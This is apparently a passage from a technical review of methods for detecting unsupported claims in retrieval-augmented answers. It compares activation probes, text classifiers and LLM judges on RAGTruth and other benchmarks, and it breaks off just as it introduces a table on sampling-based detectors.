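A developer can test for a shortcut by editing answers. In one RAGTruth example, the record lists outdoor seating as true and WiFi as "no", but Llama-2 7B wrote that the restaurant had outdoor seating and free WiFi. Changing "free WiFi" to "no WiFi" should lower the detector's score, and changing "outdoor seating" to "no outdoor seating" should raise it. The test needs both kinds of edit, because a detector that flagged every "no" would pass the second.

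### The checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, and most of them can reuse the scores and features that the developer already has.

1. **Score each task separately.** Do the same for each generator if the data records it, and report the averages beside the pooled score. A pooled score higher than every group's score is a strong sign that different base rates are helping.

2. **Try a rule that uses only metadata.** Calculate the base rate for each task and generator from the training answers, then use it as the score for every test answer in that group. The detector has to beat this rule, not just 0.5. Less obvious shortcuts need a wider search. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one in which a language model looks at training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text.

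3. **Train a text-only classifier on the same split.** Logistic regression on the answer's word counts is enough. This classifier never receives the source, so any success within a task must come from wording, length or another property of the answer itself. If the probe does no better, there is no evidence that it measures support. A text-only detector that does compare the answer with the source, such as LettuceDetect, is useful for a different purpose, which is to find out whether the reader model is worth its cost. It also helps to run the probe again with each answer paired with the wrong source from the same task. Supported answers should now get much higher scores, and if they don't, the classifier is probably ignoring the source.

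4. **Match answers by length.** Compare only answers of similar length within the same task. Ten length groups are reasonable for a test set as large as RAGTruth's, but a few hundred answers may only be enough for three or four.

5. **Shuffle the labels.** An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between the task and the label, so it can't expose a shortcut. Shuffling the training labels within each task keeps that link and removes most others. In the example with tasks A and B, a classifier trained this way could still learn to tell the tasks apart and score about 0.80 on the real test labels. The real detector's score should be clearly higher than that.

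The labels have to be shuffled before training and choosing the layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, which gives a score of about 0.5 even if the training procedure has a leak. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Its shuffled-label test accounted for that choice and produced an average AUROC of 0.588, with 5% of the shuffles scoring above 0.664. In that test, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 would not have been clearly better than chance.

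## How detectors fare on new tasks and datasets

A shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another, so testing a detector on unfamiliar data is a harder check than any of those above. Published results range from no better than guessing to almost as good as on familiar data.

### Results close to guessing

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama-2 7B wrote the answers, and Llama 3 70B labelled them by comparing them with reference answers. The table shows each detector's score on SQuAD after training on different parts of RAGTruth and, in the last column, after training on SQuAD itself.

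| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All of RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 0.508 | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.489 | 0.527 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.668 |
| SAPLMA | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.558 | 0.552 | – |

The last column shows that Llama-2 7B's activations contain some useful information about SQuAD answers. Detectors trained on RAGTruth didn't use it, even when they were trained only on RAGTruth's questions, the task most like SQuAD. Logistic regression and the random forest did no better when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, scoring 0.448 to 0.541.

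Part of this failure may come from the threshold. Most of these figures appear to be balanced accuracy, which falls to 0.5 if unfamiliar data push every score to the same side of the threshold, even if the detector still ranks the answers well. This happened to the sparse autoencoder classifier, which flagged every RAGTruth answer after training on SQuAD. SAPLMA's figures, however, look like true AUROCs, because they vary even where it flagged every answer. They were also close to 0.5, so at least one detector no longer ranked answers much better than chance.

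Dubanowska and colleagues also trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another. Logistic regression scored 0.446 to 0.560 on the new task, but it was already weak on the task it trained on (0.556 to 0.601). SAPLMA did better on data-to-text answers after training on summaries (0.653) than after training on data-to-text answers (0.533), but only 27 of the 150 data-to-text test answers were supported, so chance could easily explain the difference.

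ReDeEP has settings to tune rather than a large classifier to train, but it also does worse on a dataset it wasn't tuned on. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another set of source-based answers, was 0.622 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

### Transfer between six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT, their detector based on changes between layers, on every pairing of six datasets. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns.

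| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
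| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

Of the 30 scores on unfamiliar datasets, 21 are between 0.45 and 0.55. However, the detectors trained on MedHallu, Legal and RAGTruth scored below 0.5 even on their own datasets, so half of the 30 scores come from detectors that had learned nothing useful. The detectors' scores on their own datasets are also lower than those in the paper's main results, where DRIFT reached 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.91 on HaluBench. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

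Three detectors had AUROCs between 0.307 and 0.346 on HaluBench, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.693. Its scores were therefore related to the label, but in the wrong direction, and a developer could not discover this without labelled HaluBench answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that detectors transfer well between datasets of the same type. They distinguish datasets that put the answer text in the prompt from those with freely generated answers. Their example is a score of 0.725 for transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench, but they classify HaluEval as putting the answer in the prompt and HaluBench as having freely generated answers.

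### Where detectors transferred better

Rathmayr and colleagues got much better results when they trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval's 30,000 answers. Across their four reader models, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. For three of the readers, AUROC was higher on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's. Dialogue may have been harder because RAGTruth has none. The same reason can't explain the summary scores, which were 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth, because RAGTruth includes summaries.

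The high scores on questions may be partly due to known flaws in HaluEval, whose planted answers differ from the correct ones in wording and tend to be longer. Length is a particular concern because it also predicts the label for RAGTruth's questions, so a probe that had partly learned to flag long answers would do well on both datasets' questions. Length barely predicts the label for RAGTruth's summaries, and the probe transferred worst to summaries. Comparing only HaluEval answers of similar length would show how much the high scores depend on length.

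*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors. A detector trained on RAGTruth itself had an AUROC of 0.840, and one trained on PsiloQA, another dataset with token labels, had an AUROC of 0.744. When a detector was trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, AUROC was only 0.634. The paper attributes the difference between the two cross-dataset results to the training data, because 53% of PsiloQA's tokens are unsupported compared with 5.6% of RAGTruth's. But the test sets also differ, and PsiloQA may simply be harder.

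The type of feature seems to matter too. *TriLens* (2026) compares three detectors on four benchmarks, including TriviaQA, SQuAD and HaluEval, training on one and testing on the others.

| Detector | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens (entropy of each layer's next-word prediction) | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.059 |
| ICR Probe (one score per layer) | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.087 |
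| SAPLMA (hidden state) | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.100 |

The two detectors that summarise each layer in a few features lost less performance than the one that used a full hidden state. A classifier with fewer features has fewer ways to learn the peculiarities of one dataset. But even SAPLMA stayed well above chance here, so the failure to transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD doesn't happen with every pair of datasets.

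Detectors usually lose less performance when the test conditions are closer to those in training. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), detectors trained on trivia questions lost 5 to 16 percentage points in area under the precision-recall curve on two other sets of questions. In *HACK* (2025), the loss was under 5% when only the prompt setting changed and the questions came from the same dataset. Both papers test whether answers are true, not whether a source supports them.

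### How a longer source can reverse a signal

Singh and colleagues attribute one failure to a difference in source length between training and testing. They trained their detector on sources cut to 1,200 characters, then tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking datasets whose sources average about 3,000 characters. The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.671 to 0.699 across seven reader models, compared with 0.750 for MiniCheck, a text-only model built to check claims against a source.

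Six to nine of the detector's signals reversed direction, depending on the reader. Two signals, the size of the feed-forward layers' output and the answer's word overlap with the source, reversed for every reader. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose every claim has 20 distinct words. Supported claims share 16 of them with the source, and unsupported claims share 12.

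| Source | Overlap, supported claim | Overlap, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Short (150 distinct words) | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Long (400 distinct words) | 0.040 | 0.029 |

A classifier trained on short sources would learn a boundary at an overlap of about 0.09 and treat every claim about a long source as unsupported, because overlap is lower for long sources. This drop can't reverse the ranking of supported and unsupported claims if it affects them all alike, and the supported claim still has the higher overlap in both rows. Singh and colleagues nevertheless blame the drop for the reversal.

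Reversal also requires source length to be related to the label. Suppose 80 of 100 claims about short sources are unsupported, but only 20 of 100 claims about long sources are. Most unsupported claims then have an overlap of 0.076 and most supported ones 0.040. The supported claim has the higher overlap in only 3,600 of the 10,000 pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, so the AUROC is 0.36. Overlap would rank claims perfectly within each group but tend to rank unsupported claims higher when the groups are combined. LLM-AggreFact's ten datasets could easily differ in this way, and scoring each one separately would show whether they do.

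Cutting the sources could also have harmed training, because some claims labelled as supported would have lost their evidence.

Six signals kept their direction with every reader. One of them is the score from HHEM-2.1, the separate text-only detector, although Singh and colleagues say that all six measure the reader's internal state. Across the seven readers, the correlation between the number of reversed signals and performance on new data is only about −0.55, although they say that the number directly predicts performance. Qwen2.5 7B, with nine reversed signals, did slightly better than Pythia 1.4B, with six.

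Singh and colleagues expect to cut the gap with MiniCheck to between one and three percentage points by training on 2,000-character sources and adding two claim-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, but they haven't tested this. Changing both at once would make it unclear which had helped. A quicker way to test whether source length causes the gap would be to score only the LLM-AggreFact claims with sources under 1,200 characters. If it does, the gap should nearly disappear on those claims.

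### Why scores on RAGTruth disagree

Researchers disagree about how well these detectors work on RAGTruth, even when the detectors are trained on it. One of the higher sets of scores below comes from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detection methods on 17 datasets under the same conditions. For RAGTruth, four models each wrote new answers to the prompts, and GPT-4o mini labelled them.

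| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Dubanowska and colleagues | OpenHalDet | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 21 methods | Logistic regression | SAPLMA | Logistic regression |
| Score | 0.39–0.57, one at 0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Training answers | 400 | At most about 2,500 | 60% of the new answers | 15,090 |
| Answers from | Unclear | Llama-2 7B | The model being probed | Six generators |
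| Labels from | People | People | GPT-4o mini | People |
| Tokens used | Varies | Last | Average | Average |
| Tasks scored | Together | Separately | Together | Together |

The gap between the results of Dubanowska and colleagues and those of Rathmayr and colleagues can mostly be explained by how they were scored. Scoring the tasks separately lowers Rathmayr and colleagues' best AUROC from 0.894 to 0.859. Dubanowska and colleagues reported balanced accuracy instead, with values of 0.64 to 0.69. These correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.76 if the scores of supported and unsupported answers follow bell curves of equal width and the best threshold is used.

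Training size and pooling can explain the rest. In Rathmayr and colleagues' pooling test, which used only 5,000 answers, AUROC was 0.632 to 0.703 with the second-last token's activations and 0.733 to 0.803 with averaged activations. The range for averaged activations is close to SAPLMA's in OpenHalDet, but the match could be partly coincidental because the OpenHalDet answers come from newer models and were labeled by machine.

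Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results are much harder to explain. In their table, one method scored 0.39 on RAGTruth and another scored 0.78, yet they call the benchmark unsolved and say that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The method that scored 0.78 measures how much the model's hidden states vary across ten sampled answers to a prompt. It doesn't use the hidden states of one particular answer, so it may be detecting prompts that tend to produce errors.

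None of the obvious differences is large enough to explain scores near 0.5:

- **Training size.** Belikova and colleagues scored 0.737 on RAGTruth questions with only 250 labelled answers.
- **Pooling.** DRIFT averages over the answer's tokens and SAPLMA uses the last one, but they scored 0.47 and 0.46.
- **Precision.** Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed their models to 4 bits. The same compressed model reached 0.91 on HaluBench, also with 400 training answers.
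- **Chance.** The test set had only 100 answers, so a detector that is really guessing would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would almost never score 0.47.

The low scores may come from a mismatch between answers and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the model responded freely to RAGTruth's prompts and that human experts labelled the responses. But RAGTruth's annotators labelled only the answers of the six original generators. If Llama 3.3 70B wrote new answers and the experiment gave them the old labels, those labels would not reliably describe the new answers, and even a perfect detector would score poorly. If the model instead read the original answers, the low scores remain unexplained. Rerunning the experiment on RAGTruth's official split, after checking that each label belongs to its answer, should show whether mismatched labels caused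 the low scores.

### Other languages

Nearly all of these experiments use English text. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on one language and tested them on another, using 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic and a separate set of Arabic questions called HalluScore. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were true. The detectors were small neural networks that used features from hidden states, attention and token probabilities as input. The table gives AUROC across the six models.

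| Tested on | Trained on | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | The same | 0.719 | 0.673–0.829 |
| | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.584 | 0.439–0.664 |
| | HalluScore | 0.588 | 0.508–0.646 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | The same | 0.745 | 0.647–0.794 |
| | TruthfulQA, English | 0.626 | 0.433–0.780 |
| | HalluScore | 0.676 | 0.444–0.744 |
| HalluScore | The same | 0.681 | 0.570–0.798 |
| | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.699 | 0.545–0.865 |
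| | TruthfulQA, English | 0.650 | 0.577–0.756 |

Testing detectors on the same questions in another language lowered average AUROC by 0.12 to 0.14, but the effect varied widely between models. With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English did as well on Arabic (0.780) as one trained on Arabic (0.776). With Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors did worse than guessing when transferred from English to Arabic or from Arabic to English.

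On HalluScore, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better on average than those trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is a cleaner training set. But the HalluScore results are unreliable because nearly all the answers were false. Phi-4-mini's F1 implies only nine of its 206 test answers were correct, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.1.

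The cross-language results also depend on rescaling the features of each language separately, which might not be possible in deployment. Alansari and colleagues did this because token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic, and they used the test answers themselves to set the scale. This needs no labels, but a developer would have to collect a batch of answers in the new language before scoring any of them. The questions also came without a source text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether support detectors transfer between languages.

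### No detector leads everywhere

A detector can work poorly even on the dataset it was trained on. OpenHalDet tested each trained detector on the same dataset it had learned from, and SAPLMA's AUROC still ranged from 0.57 on news summaries with Llama 3.2 3B to 0.93 on tool calls with Llama 3.1 8B.

Li and colleagues divide detectors into three families: those that need only text, those that use token probabilities, and those that use internal activations. No family scores highest in every case. For Llama 3.2 3B, the families' average scores were almost equal, at 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659 respectively. The activation family's average understates its best detectors because it includes several weak methods. Individual methods in that family averaged between 0.567 and 0.755 with the same model.

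The best detector for a given dataset also depends on which model wrote the answers. The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth for three detectors that use hidden states and for perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the answer was to the model.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0.652 | 0.792 | 0.837 |
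| PRISM | 0.620 | 0.802 | 0.603 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity | 0.621 | 0.708 | 0.690 | 0.738 |

PRISM was the best of the four detectors with Llama 3.1 8B and the worst with Qwen3 8B, so a detector chosen from results on one model could be a poor choice for another. SAPLMA was never far behind the best detector, which makes it a safer choice when there is no time to compare several. All these tests used activations from the model that wrote the answer, and the rankings might differ if the activations came from a separate model reading it.

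### Remedies that researchers have tested

There is only weak evidence that training on a mix of datasets helps detectors work on new ones. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two of three datasets and tested them on the third.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Linear probe | Trained input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
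| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Two training datasets may be too few, and these three have little in common. Singh and colleagues trained their detector on a mix of five datasets, and it scored well above chance on LLM-AggreFact, with AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.768. They don't report how their RAGTruth-only classifier did on LLM-AggreFact, so it isn't clear whether the other four datasets helped. Adding those four slightly lowered AUROC on RAGTruth itself.

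Using more layers may also help. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a probe that processes all of a model's layers together. On unfamiliar domains, the probe did better than both logistic regression on the single best layer and a majority vote among separate probes for every layer.

The best-supported way to get a detector for a new task is to label answers from that task and train on them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's two best detectors came close to their highest AUROC with 250 labelled examples on TruthfulQA and 20 on HaluBench. These detectors were trained from scratch, so the results don't show whether starting from an existing detector would help. A developer could test this by adding the existing detector's score as a feature and checking whether cross-validated AUROC improves.

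A small set of labeled answers from the new task or dataset can be enough to check whether an existing detector still works. With 25 supported and 25 unsupported answers, the standard error of AUROC is at most about 0.08. That is too large to choose between two good detectors, but small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.8 from chance (0.5), or to identify a detector that now tends to rate supported answers as more likely to be unsupported than the answers that actually are.

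## How the method compares with other detectors

A developer who has labelled a few thousand answers can also use them to train a detector that works from text alone, without a reader model. Alternatively, the developer can ask a large language model whether each answer contains unsupported claims, which requires no labels. The activation method is worth using only if it detects unsupported claims better than these alternatives or matches them more cheaply.

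### A text classifier trained on the same answers

The closest rival is LettuceDetect, the text-only detector that marked unsupported words for InterpDetect. To build it, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained two sizes of ModernBERT on RAGTruth. ModernBERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. LettuceDetect takes the source, question and answer and estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported. The large version has 396 million parameters, far fewer than most reader models.

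LettuceDetect learns from RAGTruth's word-level labels and, unlike a probe, adjusts the model's weights in training. Rathmayr and colleagues ran LettuceDetect and their own probes on the same 2,700 test answers.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
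| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 3B probe, averaged | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 14B probe, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probes rank answers better than LettuceDetect-large but have a lower F1. With the 14B reader, the probe's AUROC is 0.030 higher (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045). Changing the threshold wouldn't close the F1 gap, because each probe's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was already within 0.006 of the best any threshold could give.

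The two measures can disagree because AUROC also depends on how a detector ranks the answers below the threshold. LettuceDetect gives many answers a score near zero, so it probably ranks them poorly. The probe may therefore be better mainly at ranking answers that LettuceDetect would pass. If so, it would suit an application that must catch nearly every unsupported answer and can tolerate many false alarms.

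### Why averaging the two works

The blended score is 0.45 times LettuceDetect's highest token score plus 0.55 times the probe's probability. Suppose LettuceDetect wrongly scores a supported summary higher than an unsupported one, 0.40 to 0.30, while the probe gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The blended scores are 0.29 and 0.575, so the unsupported summary correctly ranks higher. If the probe had also scored the supported summary higher, the blended score would have been wrong too.

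A rough calculation puts the correlation between the two detectors' errors at about one third. It assumes that their scores follow bell curves of equal width. In that case, averaging the scores would give an AUROC of about 0.95 if the errors were independent and 0.88 if they were perfectly correlated. The actual AUROC was 0.924.

The designs offer a plausible reason for the difference. LettuceDetect uses its highest token score, so one wrong date can be enough to flag an answer, but so can one false alarm. The probe averages over the whole answer, which smooths out false alarms but dilutes short errors. The reader is also a much larger model and may be better at comparing a source with a paraphrase of it. The AUROCs by task fit that last explanation:

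| Detector | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.880 | 0.858 | 0.838 |

LettuceDetect does slightly better than the probe on data-to-text writing, where an error is often a word that conflicts with a field in the record. The probe leads by 0.092 on news summaries, which reword their sources. Kovács and Recski's published recall implies that LettuceDetect-large caught only 114 of the 204 unsupported summaries in the test set. However, the probe's lead on summaries depends on the reader, and the weakest of the four readers scored only 0.770.

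The blend's mean AUROC across the three tasks was 0.901, compared with 0.859 for the probe and 0.833 for LettuceDetect, so differences in base rates don't explain the benefit of averaging. The blend also beat both detectors on answers from each of the six generators. On GPT-4's answers, it scored 0.872, compared with 0.811 for the probe and 0.767 for LettuceDetect.

These results don't show that the second detector has to use activations. Averaging any two good detectors with different weaknesses tends to help, and a second text classifier might have raised the score as much. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report results for averaging two text classifiers.

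### Unfamiliar questions

LettuceDetect does much worse outside RAGTruth. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) compared it with other detectors on four datasets in *RAGognizer*. Two of the others, RAGognizer and HallucinationProbes, use a separate reader's activations but also adjust the reader's weights in training. The questions in one of the datasets, RAGognize, are about facts from after May 2024, and half of them have no answer in the supplied passages. The table shows AUROC for whole answers, with an asterisk where the detector was trained on the same dataset.

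| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HaluEval questions | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.919* | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| RAGognizer | 0.874 | 0.949* | 0.904 | 0.727 |

The detectors were trained on different data, so activations may not be the reason for the better transfer. Results from two separate studies allow a closer comparison, because Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on RAGTruth, which was also used to train LettuceDetect. The probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, while LettuceDetect scored 0.770 on a sample of 5,000 of them. This favours the probes, unless they are relying on the greater length of HaluEval's wrong answers.

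### Larger models trained as checkers

LettuceDetect is small, so a fairer test of activations would compare them with a model of the reader's size trained on the same labels. Researchers have trained several such models, and they have higher F1 scores on RAGTruth than any probe alone. The scores below come from Kovács and Recski's comparison, except those for the blend, the rule of flagging everything, and the 2B checker, which Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Document Grounding*.

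| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 0.517 |
| RAGAS | 0.520 |
| TruLens | 0.604 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 0.634 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.787 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.792 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on RAGTruth and other data | 0.818 |
| LettuceDetect-large and 14B probe, averaged | 0.820 |
| RAG-HAT (Llama 3 8B, trained to detect and describe errors) | 0.839 |

The 2B checker practically matches a blend of LettuceDetect and a 14B reader, and RAG-HAT beats the blend. The three larger trained models have no published AUROC here, so they might still rank answers less well than the blend. But on current evidence, a developer who has thousands of labelled answers and can train a model shouldn't expect a probe to be more accurate.

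A probe has two practical advantages. It gives a continuous score, which an application can threshold or combine with other scores, whereas the 2B checker lists unsupported phrases. A probe also needs less training. Kovács and colleagues trained their checker on 145,250 examples from seven sources, including code and the output of programming tools.

That broader training matters when the answers aren't ordinary prose. On code, the 2B checker scored an F1 of 0.60 for locating the exact unsupported characters. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.17, and two prompted models with 120 and 550 billion parameters scored at most 0.22. However, a language model had planted the errors in the code, and the checker had trained on errors planted in the same way. No one appears to have tested a probe on this benchmark.

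Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, instead build features from the relationships between retrieved documents' vectors. They report results comparable to those of large language models, and in some cases better.

### MiniCheck depends on how it is used

MiniCheck, the text-only claim checker that beat Singh and colleagues' detector on LLM-AggreFact, did poorly on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.663 and an F1 of 0.577 for the version based on Flan-T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. Its AUROC on individual tasks ranged from 0.490 to 0.605.

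The likely reason is that Rathmayr and colleagues gave MiniCheck whole answers. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system that checks one claim at a time with the same version of MiniCheck. On 120 RAGTruth answers, the system's AUROC was 0.950 for question answering and 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks. If the answers were split evenly among the tasks, the 0.950 is based on about 40 of them and could be off by several hundredths, but that wouldn't explain a gap of more than 0.3.

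MiniCheck is built to check single claims, so it may pass an answer that contains nine supported claims and one invented one. Anyone comparing a probe with MiniCheck should therefore split the answers into claims first. MiniCheck then has to run once per claim, but it is small enough to run on an organisation's own machines. *MuninAI* uses it for that reason, since private documents don't have to be sent to an outside company.

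### Large models as judges in 2025

Tan and colleagues compared InterpDetect with ten other detectors on financial questions. Seven were language models asked whether each answer was faithful to its source. The other three, RAGAS, TruLens and RefChecker, used GPT-4.1 as their judge. RAGAS splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that the source supports, and TruLens gives a similar score.

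The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, since the paper does not report them directly. They cover GPT-4.1 mini's answers, 83 of which were unsupported.

| Detector | Unsupported answers caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 5 | 0.769 |
| RAGAS | 64 | 21 | 0.762 |
| InterpDetect | 78 | 46 | 0.754 |
| TruLens | 80 | 83 | 0.650 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 3 | 0.590 |
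| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 2 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31 | 5 | 0.521 |
| RefChecker | 10 | 4 | 0.206 |

InterpDetect and GPT-5 have nearly the same F1, but InterpDetect caught 23 more unsupported answers and raised 41 more false alarms. So InterpDetect would work as a first filter before a more careful check, while GPT-5 would be better at deciding which answers to block automatically.

The test labels probably favour InterpDetect because, like its training labels, they started from LettuceDetect's marks. InterpDetect may therefore have learned to mark answers the way LettuceDetect does. Some of the 28 answers that GPT-5 did not flag may in fact have been supported. RefChecker scored low because Tan and colleagues flagged an answer only if RefChecker found a claim that contradicted the source, so an answer whose claims were merely missing from the source passed.

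### The missing size of InterpDetect's test set

Tan and colleagues don't say how many answers they tested. Precision and recall are enough to work out the number of unsupported answers and false alarms, but not the number of supported answers that a detector correctly left unflagged. TruLens flagged 163 of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so the test had at least that many, and at least 80 were supported. InterpDetect's 46 false alarms could be anywhere from a small fraction to more than half of the supported answers.

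The gap matters more for the answers by Qwen3-0.6B. The percentages imply 128 unsupported answers. InterpDetect flagged 180 answers, 115 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.747. With N answers in the test, flagging all of them would score:

F1 = 2 × 128 / (N + 128)

If the test had fewer than 215 answers, a program that flagged every answer would have scored a higher F1 than InterpDetect's 0.747. GPT-5's F1 of 0.844 on the same answers is higher than that program could have scored, because the test must have had at least the 180 answers that InterpDetect flagged.

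The instructions in Tan and colleagues' code repository start with 1,176 test questions and filter them, but don't include the number left, N. If the filter kept 62%, as it did in training, about 730 answers would remain, and InterpDetect would easily beat flagging every answer. But only 18% of those answers would be unsupported, which seems unlikely given that 44% of individual sentences in the training data were. N would be about 290 or less if at least 44% of the test answers were unsupported, and below 215 if more than 60% were.

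The repository suggests that the test questions came from a separate sample, so the test on GPT-4.1 mini's answers may not have reused training questions. Its instructions recommend the XGBoost classifier, but the published results use the support vector machine, so someone who follows them may get different scores.

### Newer judges

All of those judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are better. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 160 RAGTruth answers. The answers came from the question and summary tasks, and half were supported. The table compares it with older detectors on the same two tasks. The older detectors' rates are calculated from the precision and recall in Kovács and Recski's comparison, averaged over the two tasks.

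| Detector | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 94% | 49% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 65% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, free-form verdict | 88% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, ten-item checklist | 95% | 41% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged about half of the supported answers, and Sonnet 5.5 flagged a fifth. Sonnet's yes-or-no verdicts correspond to an AUROC of 0.84, close to the 14B probe's 0.858 on questions and 0.838 on summaries. A graded score from Sonnet would probably do better. The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while Sonnet needed none. The samples differ, and 80 answers of each kind is a small test, but the result leaves little reason to choose a probe for its accuracy. Its remaining advantages are that it costs little to run and keeps the documents in-house.

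The instructions given to a judge model can affect its results more than the choice of model. Sonnet passed 81% of supported answers when it gave a free-form verdict but only 41% when each answer had to pass ten separate checks. More than half of the supported answers to questions failed one check, which forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supports, although RAGTruth's annotators had accepted such light synthesis. When Asgari and colleagues put the same ten checks into one paragraph and asked for an overall verdict, Sonnet passed 75%. A weak result for a prompted judge may therefore reflect a poor prompt, and the same applies when the reader model is asked directly.

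RAGAS also depends heavily on its judge and the task. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), RAGAS scores from GPT-5.1 had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 50 answers. But GPT-5.1's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings of 80 answers were only moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.38).

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) covers questions that the source only partly answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as its judge, RAGAS flagged unsupported claims in all 20 hand-labelled responses, including the five in which the author found none. A judge with instructions written for the task matched the author's labels on 19 of the 20.

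### Detectors that compare several answers

Sampling-based detectors have the generator answer the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagree. They need no labels, and some work with closed models, but they take more computation than a probe, which needs only one pass through the reader. Semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, according to work that Rathmayr and colleagues cite.

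These methods don't get better results on RAGTruth, even though Li and colleagues generated five extra answers per prompt for them in OpenHalDet. The table shows AUROC, with SAPLMA's earlier scores for comparison.

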